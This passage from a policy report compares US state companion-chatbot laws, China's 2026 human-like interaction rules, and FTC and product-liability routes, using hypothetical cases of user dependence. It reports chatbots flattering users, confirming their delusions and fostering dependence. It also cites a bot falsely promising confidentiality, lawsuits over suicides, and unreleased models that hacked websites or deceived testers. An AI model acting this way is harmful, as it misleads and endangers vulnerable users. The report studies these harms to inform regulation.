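Connecticut's rule comes closest to requiring an assessment before release, because an operator can hardly know what is foreseeable without testing. The rule also defines the harm by what the chatbot is capable of, while in California capability is part of the definition of the product.

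Most states apply these duties only when an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. SB 243 requires actual knowledge. Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate users' ages, although Georgia limits this requirement according to the risk that minors will reach sexual content. Someone who has relied on a companion chatbot since age 15 loses most of the protection at 18, even if the relationship has not changed.

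### Reminders that follow the clock

Gluck and Fryc's tracker shows four approaches to regular reminders during a continuing conversation. MultiState, writing before Hawaii enacted its law, reports the same pattern but does not mention hourly reminders for minors in Georgia.

| Interval | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for everyone | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
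| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every hour for minors only | Hawaii |

In the five states in the last two rows, adults have no right to periodic reminders. California requires an initial notice to an adult only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, so a clearly labelled assistant may never have to give one.

Reminders at three-hour intervals suit a single very long session better than gradual dependence. Suppose the user in Case A talks to the assistant for 40 minutes every evening, which adds up to 120 hours over 180 days. If the law counts each evening as a separate interaction, this user never receives a reminder. A 15-year-old who spends one Sunday talking to a virtual partner might receive several.

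### What regulators will learn

California's SB 243 requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their protocols on suicidal thoughts. Under the statute, the report "shall include only the information listed", so it will not include the number of users who are dependent on a chatbot.

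Even the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If it doubles in a year, the chatbot may have harmed more people, detected more crises or gained more users. The report does not have to include the number of users, which would help distinguish these explanations.

Colorado's annual reports also begin in July 2027. The law lets the attorney general add metrics to determine whether safeguards are effective and reliable, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. These metrics could produce better evidence. But in *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026), Colorado Legislative Council Staff expects the state to collect, review and publish the reports without extra money or staff, so the state seems unlikely to examine each company's methods closely.

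California's SB 1119 goes much further for children, requiring operators to comprehensively assess risks every year, including the likelihood of harm, and to undergo an independent audit. The audit reports remain confidential. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* adds that operators must assure users' ages, publish a child safety policy and provide default settings that only a parent can change.

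This is the kind of advance assessment the EU requires for high-risk systems. An earlier version of the bill referred to risks from a chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation", according to a committee analysis by the California Legislature. That wording is broad enough to include memory, notifications and months of conversation as well as single replies. Whether companies examine all of these will depend on how they and their auditors define a child safety risk.

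### Mental health chatbots

At least eight states have separate laws on chatbots that provide mental health support or claim to. Tobey and colleagues list Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont. These laws respond to a different concern, that software may do a therapist's work without a therapist's training or licence.

Gluck and Fryc distinguish three ways to define what a law covers. Illinois regulates any AI used to provide therapy that requires a licensed professional, without defining a chatbot. Bills in Alabama and Oklahoma cover systems that someone intentionally designed or modified to give therapeutic support. Bills in Pennsylvania and Louisiana apply only when the conversation is like one with a therapist and the user reasonably believes it is mental health treatment.

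A general assistant fits these definitions poorly. In Case A, the user may talk about anxiety every evening, but the provider did not design the assistant as a therapist, and the user may not consider the conversations treatment. A provider can also easily comply with a rule against posing as a professional without changing much else, because the assistant can state that it is not a therapist and then continue the same conversation.

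These laws can still cover risks that companion chatbot laws do not. Utah's law, for example, restricts advertising in conversations and sharing conversation logs for advertising, according to Gluck and Fryc.

### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act describes operators' duties in general terms such as "reasonable measures". The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, proposed rules to explain these terms on 11 August 2026. His department revised the draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. It does not appear to have issued final rules by early December, although the duties begin on 1 January 2027.

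The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) describes six rules on chatbots, covering exemptions, age estimation, disclosure, protection of minors, false claims to be a professional, and annual reports. The disclosure rule allows for improvements based on tests of whether users remain aware that they are talking to AI. The rule on professionals distinguishes false claims from role-play, so a virtual partner could play a doctor in a story if a reasonable user would not take the claim seriously.

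The rule on minors matters most for gradual harm. Tobey and colleagues explain that, when deciding whether an operator took reasonable measures, the attorney general would consider how effective its safeguards were and whether it tested, monitored, corrected and documented them. An operator that never examined whether its replies encouraged dependence in teenagers would have a weak defence. Because these are only factors to consider, they don't create a duty to assess, but they give operators a reason to do much of the same work.

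Tobey and colleagues expect the final rules to influence courts and regulators in other states with similar laws. The act's duty concerns minors, so that influence would not extend to dependence among adults.

Businesses and consumer groups want different changes. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months to comply, mostly because of separate rules on automated decisions. The department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." The industry group NetChoice (2026) wants objective safety criteria and practical ways to estimate age. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay have urged the department to strengthen the rules.

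### What the laws leave out for adults

An adult can come to believe that her neighbours are spying on her, stop seeing friends and depend on a chatbot for every decision, but never mention suicide or self-harm. In most of the twelve states, the operator would only have to provide general disclosure and reminders. The broader crisis protocols might apply once she had a severe emotional crisis or threatened someone, but she could have held the belief for months by then.

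An earlier version of California's SB 243 addressed more of this. In July 2025, the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps against strategies that increase engagement by manipulating users emotionally, and to give all users a notice before every interaction and every three hours (California Legislature, 2025). By September, it required a general notice only if someone might mistake the chatbot for a human (California Legislature, 2025). The final law does not require operators to act against manipulative engagement strategies, and its three-hour reminders are for users known to be minors.

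### Reasons for the limits

Some limits reflect concerns about free speech. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that repeated notices may count as compelled speech, and that a duty to report on users' statements raises First Amendment questions. Rules on what a chatbot may say to an adult would be even harder to defend. Colorado's legislators specified that their act does not authorise content moderation that conflicts with the US Constitution.

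Crisis protocols are also much easier to write than rules on delusion. If a user writes that she wants to die, the signal is fairly clear, and the operator can direct her to a helpline. But a user who writes that her manager is plotting against her may be deluded or may be right, and an operator that challenged every such suspicion could harm people who really are being mistreated.

Supporters of Colorado's law defended its flexible wording. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor, said that "reasonable measures" was a familiar legal standard and argued that chatbots operate "under no legal duty to consider the well-being of the user", according to AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado House advances bill restricting AI chatbots*. Murray reported in the *Denver Post* that some advocates thought the law too weak.

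ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that a ban would deprive minors of companions that can help them as tutors, coaches or therapists, and would exclude parents from the decision. This is a reasonable objection to banning a whole category, especially one whose boundaries are uncertain. Adults have an even stronger claim to decide for themselves whether to use companions.

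These arguments mostly concern bans and controls on what chatbots say. They are weaker against a duty to study what happens to long-term adult users, because that duty would not dictate a chatbot's responses or prevent anyone from using it. Companies could still object to the cost, to analysing private conversations and to publishing the results, but California has already accepted such an assessment for children.

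### Cases A and B

Both outcomes depend heavily on where the user lives.

| State | Case A: adult with a general assistant | Case B: 15-year-old with a virtual partner |
|---|---|---|
| California | Probably covered, with crisis referrals but no periodic reminders | Covered, with reminders, limits on sexual content and an annual assessment of child safety risks |
| New York | Uncertain; if covered, crisis referrals and three-hour reminders | Covered if the app shows all three behaviours, with the same basic duties and the newer ban on unsafe features |
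| Colorado, from 2027 | Probably covered, with crisis referrals and three-hour reminders | Covered, with age estimation, no rewards for longer use and measures against simulated dependence |
| Connecticut, from 2027 | Probably covered, with crisis referrals and three-hour reminders | The operator may not offer the app if listed harms are reasonably foreseeable |

In Case A, the provider could comply with the law in all four states without finding out that its assistant has repeatedly confirmed a false belief. A crisis filter would search the conversations for signs of suicide and find none. SB 243 allows users to sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, but the user would have to show an injury caused by a breach of the statute, and confirming a false belief does not breach it.

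These legislators had products like Case B in mind. The app's character, memory and emotional conversation from the first day make it a companion under California's definition, and probably under New York's if it asks unprompted questions. In California, the operator would have to look for risks to the 15-year-old before anyone complained. If she had entered a false birth date, SB 243's duties for minors might not apply, but the age checks in SB 1119 could reveal that the date was false.

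If the same 15-year-old used a general assistant instead, as most of the British teenagers did, California's and Colorado's definitions would probably still protect her. In New York, her protection could depend on whether the assistant asks how she feels before she mentions her feelings.

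## China's rules for human-like interaction services

In April 2026 five Chinese government bodies adopted the Interim Measures on human-like interaction services, China's counterpart to the US companion chatbot laws. The measures took effect on 15 July. They require a provider to assess its service at launch, for adults as well as children, including how long people use it. No US state's chatbot law requires as much for adults. But the measures apply only to "continuous emotional interaction", which may exclude a general assistant that a user gradually starts confiding in.

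### One regulation for each kind of service

China has no general AI statute. Instead, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, works with other ministries to write separate rules for each kind of service. The table draws on Xie, Ren and Zhou's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of China's AI rules, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

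| Rules | In force | What they cover | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Algorithms that select, rank or generate what users see, as in news feeds, search and online shopping | Influence on public opinion; unfair pricing |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Software that generates text, voices, music, images or virtual people | Whether content is authentic |
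| Generative AI | August 2023 | Services that generate content for the public | Training data and illegal content |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | Services that simulate a person and provide continuing emotional interaction | Dependence, crises, children and the elderly |

Under the 2022 rules, providers must register an algorithm and assess its security if their service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 rules on deep synthesis use the same test for registration. This test is poorly suited to virtual partners, which talk privately with one person at a time.

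The generative AI rules are broader but focus on content. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe a technical standard that sets out how companies should check training data and outputs for illegal material. The rules also mention addiction, but Singer and Sheehan call that part vague and found no enforcement of it.

The 2026 measures add to these earlier rules without replacing them. An app that recommends characters, gives them synthetic voices and runs on a language model could fall under all four.

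Two other texts from 2026 concern similar products. New ethics review measures require organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI work may pose ethical risks. Outside experts must also review some high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, and they could raise the issue of emotional dependence before a product exists. The CAC has also published draft rules on "digital virtual humans". The law firm Han Kun (2026) sees these rules as filling a gap between chatbots and humanoid robots, because they cover a character's appearance as well as its personality.

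This method lets officials write rules for a specific harm, much as Williams and Winters recommend for the United States. It also makes what the rules cover depend heavily on how each category is defined, and the CAC changed this category's definition considerably between the draft and the final text.

### From the draft to the final text

Article 2 of the draft that the CAC published in December 2025 covered any product or service that simulated human personality, thinking and communication and engaged in "emotional interaction" with people. The final Article 2 requires the emotional interaction to be continuing, gives care, companionship and support as examples, and lists services that fall outside the measures. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* contains a translation of the draft, and its *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI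 Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) contains a translation of the final text.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction |
| Services listed as outside | None | Customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and research |
| Dependence | Providers assess users' emotions and how dependent they are | Providers must be able to warn of overdependence, and must remind users who show signs of it |
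| Suicide and self-harm | A person takes over the conversation | The provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Virtual partners for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Banned |
| Virtual relatives for the elderly | Banned | No specific ban |
| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Singer and Sheehan pointed out that the draft's definition covered nearly every public chatbot, since most can talk about feelings if a user wants to. They doubted that the CAC wanted to impose such heavy duties on all of them while China was trying to compete in AI, and the final text supports their view.

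The word "continuing" excludes brief interactions. The draft might have covered a bank's chatbot sympathising with a customer who has lost her card, but the final text does not. This exclusion only slightly weakens protection against the harms of extended interaction, which take time to develop. However, the measures do not define "continuing", so it is unclear whether the term would cover a single night of conversation after a bereavement, or five minutes a week for a year.

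The list of services outside the rules matters more. Many people first use a chatbot for work or study, as in Case A. A chatbot language tutor that remembers a student and encourages her every evening is an educational service, but she may also come to rely on it for company.

### The safety assessment

Under Article 22, a provider must assess its service and send a report to the provincial office of the CAC when any of these things happens:

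- It launches a human-like interaction service, or adds such functions to an existing product.
- New technology causes a major change in the service.
- The service has more than 1 million registered users or more than 100,000 active users a month.
- There are risks that may affect national security or the public interest.
- The CAC or a related department prescribes another case.

Provincial or national officials can also order an assessment. A service needs one at launch, however few users it has, and the threshold for active users is 100,000, compared with 45 million for a risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act. A small companion app that no EU regulator would look at therefore has to file a report in China.

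Article 23 lists what the provider must examine, including safeguards, training data, protection of children and the elderly, complaints, and how the service recognises and responds to users in extreme situations. The provider must also examine the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service.

Duration of use is the item most likely to reveal dependence, but only if the provider reports it in enough detail. Suppose an app has 100,000 users, of whom 95% spend 5 minutes a day on it and 5% spend three hours. The average is about 14 minutes (0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 180 = 13.75), which would probably not cause concern, even though 5,000 people use the app for three hours a day. The draft also asked for the "distribution across user groups", which might have revealed these heavy users, but the final text omits it.

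The CAC removed another useful item from the draft, one that would have made providers assess how well they carried out most of their other duties, including the duty to assess each user's dependence. The final list does not mention dependence, although a reviewer could ask about it under "security safeguard measures". Article 10 also requires providers to keep monitoring risks after launch.

Provincial officials review the reports on paper once a year. They can order a new assessment if a provider has not done a proper one, and can inspect its premises if they think it necessary. App stores must check that an app's assessment and registration are in order. These rules give officials more information than California will get from its count of crisis referrals. But providers may assess themselves, whereas California's SB 1119 requires an independent audit for child safety. The Chinese measures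 also do not require anyone to publish the results.

### Dependence, reminders and virtual partners

Article 8, in Geopolitechs' translation, prohibits "excessively catering to users", making them emotionally dependent or addicted, and damaging their relationships with other people. It also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Both bans protect adults as well as children. The first comes close to a ban on sycophancy, but it is unclear whether a regulator must prove damage to the user's relationships or only excessive flattery. Article 10 also bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or cause addiction.

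After two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user how long the session has lasted. Like the three-hour reminders in US states, this one would never reach the user in Case A, who talks for only 40 minutes at a time. If a provider finds signs of overdependence, it must also remind the user that the content comes from AI, regardless of session length. This reminder has the same weakness as the EU's notices, since many dependent users already know that.

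In *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (Zhong, 2026), a newspaper article on the new rules, Yao Rong, a professor of education, argues that pop-ups and a children's mode do not prove that a company has done its duty, because the product's design may still encourage people to keep talking. One rule addresses design directly by requiring the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbidding it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there.

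Providers must also act when a user is in danger. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond soothingly and encourage them to seek help. If a user clearly intends suicide or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. In the draft rules, a human employee would take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan report that one scholar objected to this because a stranger suddenly appearing in a private conversation could make the crisis worse. An unexpected call to a parent could have the same effect on some users.

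The rules for minors are the strictest. Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual relative or partner. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services, and providers must switch users they identify as minors to a special mode or take other prescribed measures. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 60% had used AI and more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI. The survey gives some basis for concern, but it does not show that chatbots caused this preference.

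The fines are small enough that a large company could pay them from a few minutes' revenue. Regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. If a violation harms someone's life or health, the range is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. The power to stop new registrations or close the service is a much greater threat. Penalties under other laws may also apply first.

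### What the large assistants withdrew

The rules led companies to change some products before the rules took effect. Tencent removed custom characters from its assistant Yuanbao in June 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba announced in early July that they would do the same for Doubao and Qwen (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Users had built tutors, role-playing characters and companions with fixed personalities. The companies called these characters "agents", but *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (China Economic Review, 2026) distinguishes them from agents that carry out tasks, which China covered in a separate policy in May 2026.

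The assistants themselves stayed online. Lü (2026) reported in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* that Doubao told users they could create characters in Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. An industry source told Lü that a general assistant with huge numbers of user-made characters could not review them all to the required standard.

Moving characters to a dedicated app lets the provider concentrate age checks and crisis staff there. But people can still confide in an assistant that has no name or invented past, so the companies may not have removed emotional dependence by removing the features that most obviously matched the definition.

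The withdrawal may also have hurt some of the people the rules were meant to protect. Users complained that they had spent a long time with their characters and would have preferred identity checks or a paid version. Doubao let them save their conversations, but planned to make the data unrecoverable in the app after 15 October. The measures require providers to give advance notice when they end a service, but not to help users who grieve for it, as some Soulmate users did.

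### What Chinese scholars criticise

The most detailed criticism of the definition comes from Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article by two scholars at Xiamen University. They consider "emotional interaction" too abstract, and fear that regulators could waste effort on low-risk tools. They propose four indicators, not all of which a service has to meet:

- The system has a continuing series of exchanges with the same user.
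- It adapts its replies to that user's history or preferences.
- Its replies go beyond the task, for example to comfort the user or maintain the relationship.
- The service mainly exists to build a human-like relationship and not to complete tasks.

They would also rewrite Article 2 to cover services whose "main function or feature" is to create, maintain or strengthen a continuing emotional relationship. This would make the rule clearer for companies, but it would bring back the weakness of definitions based on intended purpose. The provider of a general assistant could say that the assistant's main function is to answer questions, no matter how many people use it for comfort.

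Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft China's technical standards, has suggested testing the conversation instead, according to Singer and Sheehan. Under Hong's proposal, an interaction is emotional if the system meets two of three conditions: it actively recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it shows a structured empathetic style. This could bring an assistant under the rules only while it behaves like a companion. The idea is promising for products with many uses, but a provider would have to monitor every conversation to know when the rules applied. The test also measures emotion at one moment, so it would need another criterion to establish that the interaction was continuing.

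Dong and Wang also object that the final measures do not define "provider", and so do not separate the company that runs a companion app from the company that supplies its model. They add that the measures identify vulnerable users only by age, which leaves out adults with mental illness or intellectual disabilities. They recommend assessing each user's risk before allowing access to highly immersive functions, modelled on the checks financial firms make before selling risky investments. This might protect someone prone to delusions, but it would also give companion apps a record of their users' mental health. Dong and Wang acknowledge this and would forbid companies to use the results for commercial profiling.

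Ma Yufei argues in Legal Daily's *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026) that rules should regulate the continuing relationship rather than the individual output. A chatbot's emotional effect depends on the strength, frequency and timing of its replies, and its memory gives it growing influence over one person. Reviewing single replies cannot detect either effect. The remaining difficulty for Ma is turning phrases such as "excessively catering" into something a technical standard can measure, because agreement with a user might be excessive in one conversation and justified in another.

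### The same rules and political control

A critic could object that the measures also serve political censorship. The first prohibition in Article 8 covers content that incites subversion, undermines national unity, promotes "historical nihilism" or conflicts with "core socialist values". The ban on causing dependence is fifth on the list. Training data must also comply with core socialist values, and a risk to national security triggers a new assessment.

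The duties to protect users make this more troubling, because a provider has to analyse intimate conversations to notice dependence or a crisis. It must also keep network logs and collect information such as the user's age or an emergency contact. Analysing the conversations could also identify a user who complains to a virtual partner about the government. The measures require providers to protect privacy, but the CAC both oversees those protections and enforces the political rules.

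*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws and presents the Chinese approach more favourably. Xin argues that the US laws leave people to manage their own relationships with chatbots except in extreme cases, while China builds values into the technology and treats users as members of families and communities. This fairly explains why China's rules address dependence among adults, but it also shows the danger of letting the state choose the values.

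The objection does not mean that the rules on dependence are a pretext for political control. China's generative AI rules already controlled political content, and Singer and Sheehan see the new regulation as moving beyond those controls to a wider range of social risks. Other countries could also adopt the assessment at launch, or the duty to report duration of use, without the political prohibitions, though they would still have to decide who may read the conversations.

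### Case A: a work assistant used as a confidant

Whether the measures cover Case A depends first on how to read the list of excluded services. In Geopolitechs' translation, the list includes customer service, work assistants and several others, "and other services that do not involve continuous emotional interaction". The condition about emotional interaction might apply only to the "other services", which would exclude every work assistant. It might instead apply to the whole list, which would exclude a work assistant only as long as it involves no continuous emotional interaction.

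The second reading is better. The Chinese summary in Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) puts the condition after the whole list, and Latham & Watkins interpret the exclusion the same way. Under the first reading, a company could escape the rules by marketing a virtual girlfriend as a work assistant.

The assistant must still meet the main definition. Its provider could argue that it offers help with tasks and that the user made the conversations emotional. But *中國擬人化AI服務新規上路 防範情感操縱成企業合規新挑戰* (Wu, 2026) reports the accounting firm PwC's view that the product's name matters less than whether users treat the AI as almost human and may become dependent on it. On that view, Case A would qualify after a few months, but the provider would learn this only by studying how people use the assistant.

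The assistant also appears to be covered under Dong and Wang's indicators, since it meets the first three, but their rewritten Article 2 would probably exclude it. Chinese companies have acted as though the rules don't cover an assistant without custom characters. Regulators had not published detailed standards when Lü wrote in July, and in late November Ma still described the link between the law and technical standards as a problem. It therefore remains uncertain whether the rules cover Case A.

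If the measures apply, the provider must not excessively cater to the user, which could include confirming a false belief month after month. It must also assess the service and watch for overdependence. If the measures do not apply, the generative AI rules still require checks on training data and content, but a series of sympathetic replies would probably pass them.

### Case B: a virtual partner for a 15-year-old

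Case B is simpler, because the provider may not offer the product to this user at all. The ban applies regardless of whether the app harms her, her parents agree or the provider has assessed the app. This avoids the need to prove gradual harm, but it also bans virtual partners that would not have harmed a particular teenager.

Enforcing the ban depends on knowing the user's age. Zhong tried several companion apps after the rules took effect and found that some, including EVE and MoMood, required users who said they were adults to enter a name, identity number and emergency contact. This check is harder to evade than one that asks only for a birth date, although a teenager could use a parent's details.

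The provider could also change the character from a boyfriend to a best friend. The measures ban "virtual intimate relationships such as virtual relatives or virtual companions" for minors, and a friend may not count. At 15, the user is too old for the rule on guardians' consent, so the app could offer her the friend in its mode for minors, with reminders and time limits. The friend might remember as much about her and comfort her as often as the boyfriend did. The provider would have to assess the service, but if a friend falls outside the ban, she would lose her strongest protection under the measures.

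## Consumer protection and product liability: law without AI categories

Consumer-protection law and product liability apply whether or not a chatbot is legally classified as a companion, an agent or an AI system, so both can cover a general assistant that the AI-specific categories miss. But they usually take effect only after harm has occurred.

### Deception

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a company aims its product at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member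 of that group would understand the message.

In Case A, the outcome would depend on the provider's marketing. If the provider advertised the assistant as a safe place to talk through problems, while its own tests showed that the assistant often confirmed users' delusions, the FTC would have a fairly strong case. If the provider promised only help with writing and research, the FTC would have to argue that not disclosing the risk was misleading, and would need evidence that the risk was real and would have mattered to users.

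A chatbot's own replies might also count as deceptive statements. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, describes a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company later offered its users' private conversations for sale or licence. It could argue that no reasonable user would take a fictional character's promise as the company's own, but that argument is weaker when the user is 13.

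### Unfairness, applied to Case A

A practice can be unfair even if the company never said anything false. Under the statute, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

| Step | The FTC's best argument in Case A | The provider's best reply |
|---|---|---|
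| Substantial injury | Months of agreement contributed to a serious mental illness or a lost job | The user was unhappy but not injured |
| Not reasonably avoidable | The user could not tell that the assistant was reinforcing a false belief | The user could have switched off the memory or stopped using the assistant |
| Not outweighed by benefits | A less agreeable assistant would be nearly as useful | Millions of people benefit, and monitoring them would cost money and privacy |

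The first step excludes many gradual harms. In a 1980 policy statement that it still uses, the FTC said that emotional impact does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, although a risk to health can. A diagnosed illness would therefore count, but loneliness or a lost friendship probably would not on its own. The FTC can, however, add up small injuries to many people, even if they come from separate incidents. California's and New York's laws on frontier models require the injuries to come from a single incident.

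The FTC's argument at the second step is better than it might seem, because people can avoid a harm only if they notice it, and someone with a false belief does not recognise it as false. The provider's reply is stronger for dependence, since many users know they are spending too much time with a chatbot, though some may still find it hard to stop.

The result of the third step depends heavily on how the FTC describes the practice. The benefits are enormous if the practice is offering a general assistant, but much smaller if it is training the assistant to agree with users and never checking what happens in long conversations. So even under a law without AI categories, someone has to define what they are judging.

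### The FTC's study of companions

The FTC needed a working definition in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to report on their chatbots. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which ran Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025). The agency used its power under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose.

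The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* describes AI companions as generative AI that "simulates human-like communication and interpersonal relationships". This definition is broad enough to cover general assistants, and OpenAI received an order. A bot with only scripted replies would fall outside it because it is not generative. Neither Anthropic nor the company behind Replika received an order, so the definition alone did not determine which companies the FTC studied. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency chose the firms "very selectively" so that the study would not take too long.

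The companies that did receive orders had to answer the kind of questions that most AI laws leave out. In the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report*, the agency demanded:

- the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of the minutes that users spend on each product per day and per month, by age group
- any plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent
- the negative effects that the company looked for before and after release
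- the safety measures that it considered and rejected, with its reasons.

These percentiles could reveal very heavy users whom China's duration figures may hide. For example, a 95th percentile of three hours a day would show that at least one user in twenty spends at least that long with the chatbot. The FTC's public statements focus on children and teenagers, but the agency asked for figures on all users, so its data should also include adults like the one in Case A.

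The FTC has not yet given legislators or the public this evidence. In June 2026 Ferguson expected to publish the report "sometime next year". He considered this fast, since such studies usually take about five years. He told MLex that he wanted to understand the market before bringing enforcement actions.

### A separate investigation of safety incidents

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The investigation began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The investigation could lead to a lawsuit, unlike the study of companions.

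Two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it told Curi that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

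Here the focus on "incidents" affects what investigators are likely to find. A website hack happens on a particular date and the site's owner can complain about it, but the user's false belief in Case A has no such date or complainant. Investigators could still learn what a company knew about delusions or dependence from documents about safeguards and marketing, but only if they look for it.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

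Some states have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general filed coordinated lawsuits on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. They also argue that the company used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to manipulate users and build dependency.

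These lawsuits address Case A more directly than most AI statutes do. The states list encouraging paranoia and delusions among the harms, and they did not need to show that ChatGPT was a companion chatbot or a high-risk system. The states also raise concerns about agents that act against their users' intentions, which could matter for Case C. So far these are only allegations, and most of the examples involve physical harm or conduct that could lead to it.

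The FTC under Ferguson has preferred simpler deception cases. MLex cites those against a company that exaggerated the accuracy of its AI-text detector and another that advertised a "robot lawyer". In December 2025 the agency withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that people used to produce fake reviews, because it considered the complaint an undue burden on innovation. The statute had not changed in between. A broad standard gives officials this discretion, so the protection it provides depends partly on who is in charge.

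### Product, service or speech

An injured user who sues a chatbot company in the United States has to persuade a court to treat the chatbot as the right kind of thing. Lawyers have three main ways to describe it:

- If it is a product, the company can be liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. States apply this rule differently, and many still ask whether a safer design was feasible.
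- If it is a service, the user generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care.
- If its replies are protected speech, the First Amendment may block the claim, because courts are reluctant to punish companies for ideas and words.

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The judge declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

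In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. The case therefore produced no final decision, and other courts do not have to follow the earlier ruling.

The ruling works well for a missing age check, which is clearly a matter of app design, but it is harder to apply to Case A. A reply that confirms the user's suspicion expresses an idea, but the memory that stored the suspicion and the training that rewarded agreement are design choices. The user's lawyer would attribute the harm to the design, while the provider's lawyer would treat each reply separately and call it speech. The first description is more accurate, because the harm in Case A comes from the repetition of these replies.

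*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the same issue for a general assistant. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide, his parents sued in August 2025, claiming defective design, failure to warn and negligence. According to the complaint, as reported in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. Goutbeek also reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards are less effective in long conversations. That acknowledgement may help later claimants because it concerns how the product works over time rather than any particular reply.

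By June 2026, MLex had counted at least 20 wrongful death cases among US lawsuits against AI companies. Many of the California lawsuits against OpenAI now form one coordinated proceeding, and Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers expected four more to join it in October. Some lawsuits do not involve a death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a claim that ChatGPT worsened the delusions of a man with bipolar disorder and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Claims like this are the closest US courts have come to Case A. Users in some states can also sue under chatbot statutes, but only for breaches of the duties in those statutes.

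### The EU's Directive 2024/2853

EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product whether or not it contains AI, and an injured person does not have to prove negligence. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, as the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* notes.

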